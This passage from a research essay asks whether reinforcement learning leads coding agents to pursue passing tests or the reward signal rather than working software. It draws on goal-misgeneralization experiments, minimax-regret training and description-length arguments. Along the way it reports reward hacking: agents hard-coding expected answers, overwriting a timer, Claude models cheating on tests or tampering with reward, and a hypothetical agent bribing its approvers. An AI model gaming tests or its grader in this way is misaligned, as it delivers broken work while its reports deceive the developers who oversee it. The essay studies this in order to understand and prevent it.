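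Turner and Cohen disagree partly because they have different kinds of systems in mind. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy from its rewards without building a model of the world. Cohen's agent uses a world model to plan. Language models fall between the two cases. Developers usually train them with policy gradients, but after pretraining the network may already be able to predict the consequences of its actions.

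### What the agent learns first

Turner expects an agent to learn about reward only after it has learned other things, such as how to put rubbish away. This is plausible for the coding agent, which in almost every task must find the right file, understand an error message and get a function to return the right value. Facts about the grader seldom affect its choices. In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 tasks had faulty test suites, a skilled agent could receive full reward on the other 990 without considering how its work is graded. It therefore gets much more practice at pursuing the outcome and the steps towards it than at considering the grader.

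However, the agent encounters the intermediate steps most often. A program has to run without errors before anyone can tell whether it does what the customer asked, and an agent that can't yet solve the task can still learn to make error messages disappear. Frequent early practice at this could give the agent a simpler goal than producing working software.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a reason to expect a trained model to pursue the intended goal instead. The essay is about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different long-term goal later. It argues that pretraining teaches a language model what following instructions and behaving ethically mean before the model has significant goals of its own. On this account, the model only needs to adopt a goal it already understands when fine-tuning begins, so training does not need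 to produce a separate proxy. The essay puts the chance that advanced AI will become deceptively aligned by default below 1%, but says robots might be different because they have less pretraining data to learn from.

The argument depends on training including situations where a proxy gets less reward than the intended goal, because otherwise nothing corrects the proxy. This assumption may be reasonable for crude proxies, such as removing error messages, but it fails for the reward signal, because corrections from tasks with faulty test suites push the agent towards the signal. The essay sets aside models that optimise directly for reward, so even if it is right about deceptive alignment, it doesn't settle whether training produces an agent that aims to pass the tests.

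The essay may also be wrong about the order in which a model learns things. It claims that pretraining gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, because most internet text contains no clues about it. A commenter objected that "produce actions that will be rated highly" is an extremely simple objective for any model that already understands how people train it. It then matters whether a model gains that understanding before or after it acquires a goal.

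### Which correlate of reward

Turner's view predicts that an agent will pursue something that was correlated with reward early in training, which may not be what the designers intended. An agent trained on the game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Turner would count this as support for his view, though a designer who wanted the agent to get the coin would count it as a failure.

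The prediction is also compatible with some kinds of signal-directed agent. Passing tests correlates with reward, and a coding agent that can run its tests sees whether they pass from the beginning. For the reason Turner gives, it could come to aim at passing tests without thinking about reward. His argument is strongest against goals near the end of the chain, such as the logged reward or the weight update, which an ordinary coding agent never encounters as it works.

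To judge the view, we need to know which correlates an agent practises with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. This supports Turner's emphasis on early exploration. But if an agent's first strategies include reading the test file, the same dynamics would entrench that habit.

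### Models that already know about graders

In 2022, Turner noted that he hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. He returned to the question in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) and withdrew his argument that reward could become the main goal only if the agent began to seek it early, which it couldn't do before it knew what reward was. Language models have been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training could strengthen.

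Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that models' training data includes claims that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and models may act accordingly once they see themselves as such systems. He also suspects that developers could easily train a model to put reward first if they wanted to. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce such a model spontaneously.

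Access to test files weakens the argument further. The robot's trainer can keep the button out of reach, but a coding agent in a set-up like EvilGenie's may open its test files in its first few tasks, because doing so is a normal part of programming. Turner's reasoning suggests hiding the graded tests from the start of training.

*Physics of RL* describes how reward-seeking might compete with ordinary skill once a model sometimes reasons about reward. In the simplest version of its theoretical model, with a single type of task, reward-seeking can win if it performs better from the start and ordinary skill doesn't improve too quickly. If the two start out equal, reward-seeking can still win by improving much faster. The theoretical model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one doesn't help the other. The paper calls some of these assumptions unrealistic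 and doesn't test the theoretical model on real training runs.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes the opposing case from simplicity. An agent that seeks reward has a simple goal and doesn't need to reason that good grades will serve some further purpose. An agent that pursues the intended outcome doesn't need to either, so this argument counts more against the prediction of scheming than against Turner's view. In the discussion of Turner's 2022 essay, one critic argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and that gradient descent will usually find such a policy over time. Another participant answered that limited exploration could prevent this. The critic replied that this would require a reward perfectly aligned with completing the task, which is "an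 extremely strong condition".

### What would count against the view

In 2025, Turner stated what would prove his prediction wrong. A published result would have to show a system that meets his definition of a reward optimiser, choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The preference must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

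Turner would want to see a preference for reward in a model whose pretraining text didn't mention AI, or evidence that the preference survives the removal of stereotypes about misbehaving AI. Otherwise the model might only be acting out what it had read. These conditions separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining, but a developer deciding whether to trust a coding agent would worry about a preference for reward wherever it came from.

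Turner doesn't count cheating on tests by coding agents as reward optimisation, a term he reserves for attempts to raise the reward for its own sake. He calls it specification gaming when a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into its code. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) instead distinguishes training that reinforces behaviour the reward function wrongly scores highly from a model cheating on a task described in its prompt. A model can cheat on such a task long after training has ended, when no reward is at stake.

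Turner supports his prediction with an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits his view, but the rate could also be low because the model seldom thought of tampering or because other training had discouraged it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) is less favourable to his view. As training went on, a model more often followed hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions, but the researcher who ran the experiment says that nobody can tell which motive lay behind this.

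Some readers of Turner's 2025 essay doubt that his distinction matters much in practice. One thinks that OpenAI's model o3 seems to want to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task is closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the testing code can count as solving it. But this reader doubts that o3 would seize its reward circuit if it could. Another cites a model that was asked to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model hadn't touched the reward function itself. Turner's own criteria would probably count the overwritten timer, since it deceives the process that assigns the reward. It's hard to see why writing the expected answers into a program doesn't deceive that process too.

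People are also an awkward case for the view. Turner uses human motivation as evidence that learning from reward produces goals other than reward, such as caring about dogs. Yet he suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward, that choice would count as reward optimisation under his definition. He thinks pleasure and reward are different but says he doesn't know how they are related.

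Olli Järviniemi reviewed the 2022 essay favourably, retracted the review, and later restored it with a clarification. He still agrees that reward doesn't become the goal by definition, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on software tests as a real example. He is unsure how strategic such behaviour will become.

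## Do findings about features hold for the goals of reinforcement-learning agents?

Most of the evidence that networks prefer easily computed features comes from classifiers. A classifier gives one answer per input and is trained on the correct label for each. A reinforcement-learning agent may take hundreds of actions before receiving a reward. It learns only from actions it has tried, and its own behaviour determines which situations it trains on. The same bias might therefore give an agent a set of shallow habits that fail in a new environment, rather than a goal. To show that training selects among goals, researchers have to find an agent that keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them for the wrong purpose.

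In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that fit this description. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin and running to the right therefore earned the same reward throughout training.

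The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, so chance doesn't seem to have determined which of the two goals they learned. A strong shared bias towards running right explains the result better.

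An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implied, which suggests that the coin influenced them a little. Shah, Varma and colleagues (a different group from the one that built the slab features) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably reached it only by accident.

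The goal was easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and more such levels reduced it further. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. By contrast, the classifiers in the slab experiments kept relying on a feature that was right 95% of the time even though other features were always right. The comparison is loose, but when 2% of CoinRun levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the reward, and that small difference changed what the agents learned to pursue.

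### What the agent was running towards

The goals "run to the right" and "reach the wall at the end" are also both consistent with the agent's training. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time.

The agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The training algorithm uses the critic's predictions to evaluate the actor's choices. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, but the actor did not stop there. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same reward in the same training run.

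The critic, the part of the agent trained to predict reward, apparently made its predictions by detecting the end of the level. One might have expected it to represent the reward more faithfully than any other part of the agent.

These goals are inferences from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a calculation that could make such inferences more rigorous. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a policy takes through its environment:

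$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers possible goals $R$, and the second covers devices $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to what the policy sees. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward is low and, on average, its paths are more probable under the goals than under the devices. In a test on scripted paths through a small grid, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and wandered when it started elsewhere.

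They concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they rely on showing that a plausible proxy exists. The candidate goals in the grid were also all positions, so the method would not distinguish an agent that pursues the goal square from one that pursues the reward for standing on it.

### Corners, colours and keys

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues used mazes. In one, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably held the cheese.

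In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This preference for colour matches Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image networks represent colour more readily than shape, even before training.

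The Keys and Chests maze tests a kind of proxy that classifiers don't have. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it was already carrying.

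Collecting a key is a step toward reward. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it earned reward, and the two were correlated. This supports the earlier concern that a coding agent might come to pursue an intermediate step, such as getting a program to run without errors.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it may only memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but stops correlating with it later. Almost every real task meets both conditions, so in their view the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm favour the proxy. They expect the proxies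 that agents learn to be easier to pick up than the intended objective, either because they use simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often.

By these criteria, a visible test result is a much more plausible proxy for a coding agent than the number in the training log.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

Shah and colleagues give several more examples, two of which differ in kind from the mazes. In one, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has to visit five places in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. Training sometimes included a program that visited the places in the right order and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after it had gone.

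The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong place next. The agent followed the partner and was penalized repeatedly, scoring far worse than a random policy. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem and explore on its own. It could also still navigate around obstacles.

This agent could observe its reward, but it behaved as if its goal were to follow the partner. This is less surprising given how it was trained. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to treat a penalty as a reason to abandon it. Training also included a second objective, which rewarded accurate predictions of the partner's position and probably made the partner easier for the network to track. The developers of the original agent suggested training it with a wider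 range of partners.

The other example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it generated redundant questions, such as "What's 6?" before evaluating 6 + 2.

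The ten examples given to Gopher fit two goals, "ask for each unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The written instruction favoured the first because it described a computer that provides the answer once all the variables are known. Gopher's weights didn't change during this task, so the ambiguity between the goals doesn't depend on reward. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone, so they count this case as goal misgeneralization.

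Their account allows for either goal but does not predict which one training will produce. They think inductive biases will usually make one much more likely than the other. They note that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so these examples are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Why average reward tolerates rare exceptions

Adding levels that separate the goals worked in CoinRun, but a developer also needs to know how many are enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible reward. In the maze, these are mostly levels where the cheese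 is not in the corner.

Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward $V$ satisfies

$$V(\pi_{\text{corner}}) \ge V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \alpha$$

Training seldom finds the best policy. If it may stop at any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can return the policy that goes to the corner. If a share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets in use is distinguishing, that policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.8 in use. This result shows only that such a policy is good enough for training to return,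 not how likely training is to return it, because the analysis leaves out inductive bias.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train on regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far its reward falls short of the best that any policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is lowest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse stops ignoring it. An adversary that looked only for low reward could choose levels where no policy can earn much, which would teach the mouse little. An adversary that seeks high regret has no reason to choose an unsolvable maze, because regret there is zero.

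A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. This guarantee holds whatever the share of distinguishing levels in the original training mix.

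The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with methods that approximate this ideal. They used three small mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training misgeneralized in the cheese maze and in a version of Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third maze, where the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, about 1% was enough to prevent this. A developer therefore can't assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun will be enough elsewhere.

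The regret-based methods usually did better. One stored levels with high estimated regret and replayed them, and another also made random edits to them. All the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When a solver calculated the best possible reward exactly, the editing method succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

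However, the practical methods fell short of the guarantee in two ways. First, the replay method can only reuse levels it has already come across, so it failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. The editing method could succeed even when the original mix had none, but only if its edits could create them. Second, without a solver, the researchers had to estimate regret using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level in place of the best possible reward. This estimate was unreliable in Keys and Chests because the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck in levels with few chests, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

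The guarantee also assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. For a coding agent whose reward is the test suite's verdict, passing the suite corresponds to the cheese, because it determines the reward, and working software corresponds to the corner. In the earlier example of 10 faulty suites among 1,000 tasks, an outcome-directed agent loses reward only on those 10. Ordinary training could leave that behaviour in place, as it does with a mouse that goes to the corner. An adversary that looks for regret would keep presenting the faulty suites until the agent learned to satisfy them. Minimax regret would therefore favour the signal-directed policy unless someone corrected the tests first.

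### A language model that learns Tic-Tac-Toe

The networks in the mazes started from random weights, whereas a coding agent starts as a pretrained language model. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes inside such a model. They trained three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to play Tic-Tac-Toe, rewarding correct format, legal moves and best moves. The strongest model chose the best move 8% of the time before training and about 76% after.

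Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so the researchers could label every one exactly. They trained linear decoders to read properties of each position from the activity in a middle layer, with a score of 1 for perfect decoding and 0.5 for guessing. Whose turn it is and how far the game has progressed are easy to read from the prompt, and the decoders scored 1.000 on both before and after reinforcement learning. The strategic situation, such as whether the player must block a threat, takes some working out. The decoders scored 0.686 on it before and 0.684 after, so the model played much better without representing strategy in a form the decoders could read more easily.

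The researchers conclude that training changed which features dominate. They reduced the activity in a middle layer to a two-dimensional map and measured how cleanly its main axis separated different kinds of position. Separation by stage of the game increased 8.5 times, while separation by turn fell to a seventeenth of its earlier value. A more direct measure, without the map, confirms only part of this. The share of variation along the largest axis explained by turn fell from 15% to 6%, but the share explained by stage of the game stayed near 20%.

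The model's behaviour gives clearer evidence that it depends on how the prompt presents the board. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a diagram drawn in text characters instead of describing it in words. It also made little use of symmetry. When two boards were rotations or mirror images of each other and each had a single best move, the model chose corresponding moves only about 60% of the time.

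Nagar and Tan also tested which activity determines the move. They ran the model on one board and replaced part of its activity with that from a similar board with a different best move. When they did this in a late layer, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement in the middle layers changed nothing. They therefore did not show that the features training had made more prominent drive the decision.

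This study is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning builds on features the model can already compute. It doesn't test whether models tend to learn an easy rule over a hard one when both earn the same reward. The models are also small and learned only one game.

The study does reveal a weakness in the test suggested earlier, in which a developer compares how easily decoders can read "the software works" and "the suite passes" from a pretrained model. If both are perfectly readable, as turn and progress were here, the comparison can't separate them. Decoders in the same study could also perfectly distinguish legal boards from boards that can never occur in a real game, but the model, which had never been trained to flag impossible boards, played on as usual. To find out which feature an agent uses, the developer would also have to change the feature inside the model and see whether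 the agent's choices change.

### What these agents could know about their reward

These experiments can test whether an agent pursues its reward signal only if it can observe the signal or interfere with it.

| Experiment | What the policy receives | Can it observe its reward? | Can it interfere with how reward is assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, mazes, Keys and Chests (Langosco and colleagues) | The current screen, with no memory of earlier ones | No | No |
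| Following a partner (Shah and colleagues) | Its surroundings and its past reward | Yes | No |
| Evaluating expressions (Shah and colleagues) | A written instruction and ten examples | There is no reward | No |
| Minimax-regret mazes (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | A grid marking the contents of the maze | No | No |
| Tic-Tac-Toe (Nagar and Tan) | A text describing the board | No | No |

Each agent could earn more or less reward by playing well or badly, but none could change the rule that assigned it. The maze experiments therefore test whether an agent pursues one feature of the world or another, such as cheese or a corner. Going to the cheese would not have shown that the agent was outcome-directed in the sense that matters for a coding agent, because an agent that wanted the reward for its own sake would have taken the same path.

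The definition of goal misgeneralization also excludes agents that pursue the reward signal, because a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it. A coding agent that aims to pass its test suite keeps scoring well even when its software is broken, so a developer who looked only for a drop in reward would never notice the problem. Langosco and colleagues draw this distinction when they separate goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward.

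Only the agent that followed a misleading partner could have used its reward as evidence about what to do. It kept following the partner after the penalties began, which is some evidence against the idea that observing a reward is enough to make an agent pursue it. But an agent that wanted to visit the right places would also have stopped following. The agent had acquired a third goal, distinct from both the reward and the intended outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would favour the reward signal over the outcome. It also doesn't refute Cohen, who assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as people do.

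Still, the experiments support one part of the argument from classifiers. When two goals earn the same reward, inductive bias can lead repeated training runs to the same one. That goal may be something simple to detect, or something the agent often achieves on the way to its reward. For a coding agent, passing tests and a message reporting them are features of its environment, as keys and walls are for game-playing agents, so these findings apply to them fairly directly. The findings are much less informative about whether a coding agent will pursue the score in a log file or the approval of a grader it never encounters. Shah and colleagues describe a coding system whose goal is to get people to click the button that accepts its changes, and which eventually steals money to bribe them, but this example is hypothetical. Their system learns from the internet that it is a neural network under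 human supervision, which none of the game-playing agents could have known.

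## Do grading errors and varied training favour the signal?

In the maze experiments, researchers could correct a wrong goal by adding levels with the cheese away from the corner. Faulty test suites also distinguish between a coding agent's two possible goals, but they reward pursuing the signal over the intended outcome. The agent also trains on many kinds of task, and aiming to satisfy the grader is useful in all of them. Grading errors and variety might therefore both push training towards the reward signal. Two theoretical models describe these effects mathematically. Marty and colleagues model how a learner trades the length of a rule against its accuracy, and *Physics of RL* models how reward-seeking could spread from one kind of task to others.

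### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. If the labels follow a pattern, the shortest message is a rule that predicts them, followed by corrections where the rule is wrong. Encoding a label to which the rule gave probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a label predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.015 bits and one given only a 1% chance takes about 6.6 bits. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that makes the whole message shortest.

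If a learner follows this principle, then on average over datasets with $N$ examples it picks the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $p^*$ is the true relation between inputs and labels, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of extra bits needed per label when the sender uses $p$ instead of $p^*$. Randomness in the labels that no rule could predict adds the same number of bits under every rule, so it does not affect the comparison.

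The length of a rule is fixed, but the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes grows with the number of examples. A longer rule that predicts better will therefore eventually need fewer bits in total than a shorter one. If it is $\Delta L$ bits longer and saves $\Delta D$ bits per example, this happens after $\Delta L / \Delta D$ examples.

Nobody can read the length of a rule off a network's weights, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule, with fewer examples meaning a shorter rule. They train networks on growing samples in which only one feature carries information about the label, and add up how much worse these networks predict new examples than the final network does. Length in this sense depends on the learner and is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. Marty and colleagues suggest pretraining shortens complex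 rules, because the network has already learned much of the structure they need.

### More data can help or hurt

Suppose a robust rule competes with a simpler shortcut that predicts the label less well. The learner uses the shortcut when it has little data, but switches to the robust rule once the penalty for the shortcut's mistakes exceeds the penalty for the robust rule's extra length. More varied training data can make this switch happen earlier by making the shortcut less reliable.

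In the opposite case, the robust rule is the simple one, and a more complex rule fits the training data even better by using clues that hold only in that data. With enough data, training then selects the complex rule instead of the robust one. The amount of data therefore has to be large enough to rule out the crude shortcut but small enough that the complex rule's better fit doesn't outweigh its complexity.

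Marty and colleagues tested both cases with a version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In the shortcut case, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. In the other case, the shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. The images came from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour and environment together determined the label exactly. A pattern of pixels at the edge of each image identified the environment, but the network had to memorise 100 different patterns to use it.

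They trained networks on datasets of many sizes and then scrambled one feature at a time, as in the slab experiments. In the shortcut case, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the other case, networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the edge patterns when they had a lot of data. The switches happened close to the dataset sizes the theory predicted, and predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations they tried. Making the colour less reliable caused networks to switch to shape at smaller dataset sizes, and adding edge patterns to memorise caused them to switch away from shape at larger ones.

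This is good evidence about small networks on a simple task. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating the length of a rule requires training new networks from scratch at many dataset sizes. The predictions came from training the same kind of network on each feature separately, so the experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone and how well that feature predicts the label are enough to forecast which one it will use when both are present. In the theory, the learner jumps from one feature to the other, but the real networks moved gradually and used a mixture in between.

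### A coding agent with a faulty test suite

The formula can be applied to the coding agent, with invented figures that serve only as an illustration. Imagine a learner that predicts whether an episode will earn reward. The outcome rule, "reward if the software works", takes 1,000 bits to describe. The signal rule, "reward if the suite passes", takes 1,600 bits. Suite and software disagree in 1% of episodes, equally often for working and for broken programs. The signal rule predicts every reward. The outcome rule can do no better than 99% confidence, which costs it

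$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits per episode}$$

The signal rule is 600 bits longer, so it becomes the cheaper one after about 600 / 0.081 ≈ 7,400 episodes.

| Share of episodes in which suite and software disagree | Bits the outcome rule loses per episode | Episodes until the signal rule is cheaper | Disagreements by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | about 7,400 | about 74 |
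| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 53,000 | about 53 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | about 410,000 | about 41 |
| None | 0 | Never | None |

The last column shows that the signal rule needs a few dozen disagreements to overtake the outcome rule, however thinly they are spread. Repairing nine out of ten faulty suites makes the switch take about seven times as long, but it still happens if training continues long enough. With no disagreements, each further episode adds the same number of bits to both rules, so the outcome rule keeps its 600-bit lead.

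All this assumes that the outcome rule is shorter than the signal rule. If the signal rule took 1,000 bits and the outcome rule 1,600, the signal rule would start out 600 bits shorter, and every disagreement between the two would widen the gap. Training would then favour the signal rule however long it ran, even with a perfect test suite. Better tests can therefore help only if the agent already finds the intended outcome easier to learn.

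Adding a crude proxy produces both of Marty and colleagues' cases in one training run. Suppose the rule "reward if no error messages appear" takes 300 bits to describe and matches the reward in 80% of episodes. Of the three rules, it gives the shortest total description of the data up to about 1,100 episodes. The outcome rule gives the shortest from there to about 7,400, and the signal rule after that. More of the same data that moves the agent from the proxy to the outcome rule would therefore move it to the signal rule.

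An agent could also keep the outcome rule and memorise the exceptions. If training cycles through the same 1,000 tasks and 10 of them have faulty suites, a list of those 10 takes about 78 bits. The outcome rule with this list takes 1,078 bits and predicts every reward, so the signal rule never overtakes it, however often the agent repeats the tasks. A real network would need more bits than this to recognise the 10 tasks, but the list could grow by more than 500 bits before the signal rule became shorter. If every task is new, the list has to grow by about 0.081 bits per task, and the outcome rule loses its advantage after roughly 7,400 tasks. On this account, increasing the number of different tasks with faulty grading moves an agent towards the signal much more than extra practice on a fixed set does.

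A related result comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical framework for models such as neural networks in which many settings of the weights compute the same thing. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare a simple solution $u$ with a more accurate but more complex solution $v$. The simple one remains preferred as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}{\ell(u)-\ell(v)}$$

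where $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell$ the average loss and $\lambda$ a measure of complexity. The price of complexity rises slowly with the data here instead of staying fixed, but the switch still comes. The result holds for Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities over all possible weights, and ordinary training doesn't work that way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind language models, that approached a simple general solution before ending at a complex one that memorised. Training steps seemed to play the part that additional examples play in the theory.

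They worry about the reverse of the coding agent's problem. They imagine training data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly, and a learner that still stops at a simpler approximation. More data would fix this. With a faulty test suite, the reward matches the signal perfectly and the intended outcome only approximately, so more data pushes the learner towards the signal. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the accuracy of the grading determines which solution more data eventually favours.

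### Errors that a policy can exploit

In the illustration, the signal rule could predict every mistake the test suite made, but some grading mistakes are unpredictable. A test that fails one time in a hundred because of a slow network connection rejects good and bad programs at random. Such failures penalise both rules equally, so they give the signal rule no advantage.

An equation in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. Let $r^*$ be the reward that the designers intend, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\tilde r$ the reward that the grader gives. The grader accepts incorrect answers at the rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at the rate $\rho^-$. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

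$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, for example, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so the incentive to be correct is weaker. It still favours correct answers, as it does whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1.

The errors that OpenAI's audits found in coding tests are usually systematic, because a faulty test misjudges the same kind of program each time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic errors by making an otherwise correct grader for arithmetic problems wrongly accept or reject answers that contained certain simple patterns. Some of these errors only delayed training, some left the model stuck below its best performance, and some made its performance collapse. The error rates at the start of training could not alone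 explain the differences. One reason may be that a model's answers change as it trains, so a pattern that is rare at first can become common once the grader has rewarded it.

This is a reason to reconsider thin tests, which earlier seemed to favour neither policy much. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt, and joins the pairs into a 12-digit answer. The grader checks only the last pair, so it rewards every correct answer but also answers in which only the last pair is right.

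A rule for the last replacement is part of the rule for all six, so it should be shorter. It also earns just as much reward, so on the description-length account no amount of data would give the full rule a shorter total description. A thin grader can therefore favour the signal through simplicity, because when two skilled policies earn equal reward, the simpler one does only what the grader checks. A strict grader with systematic errors favours the signal through the reward itself.

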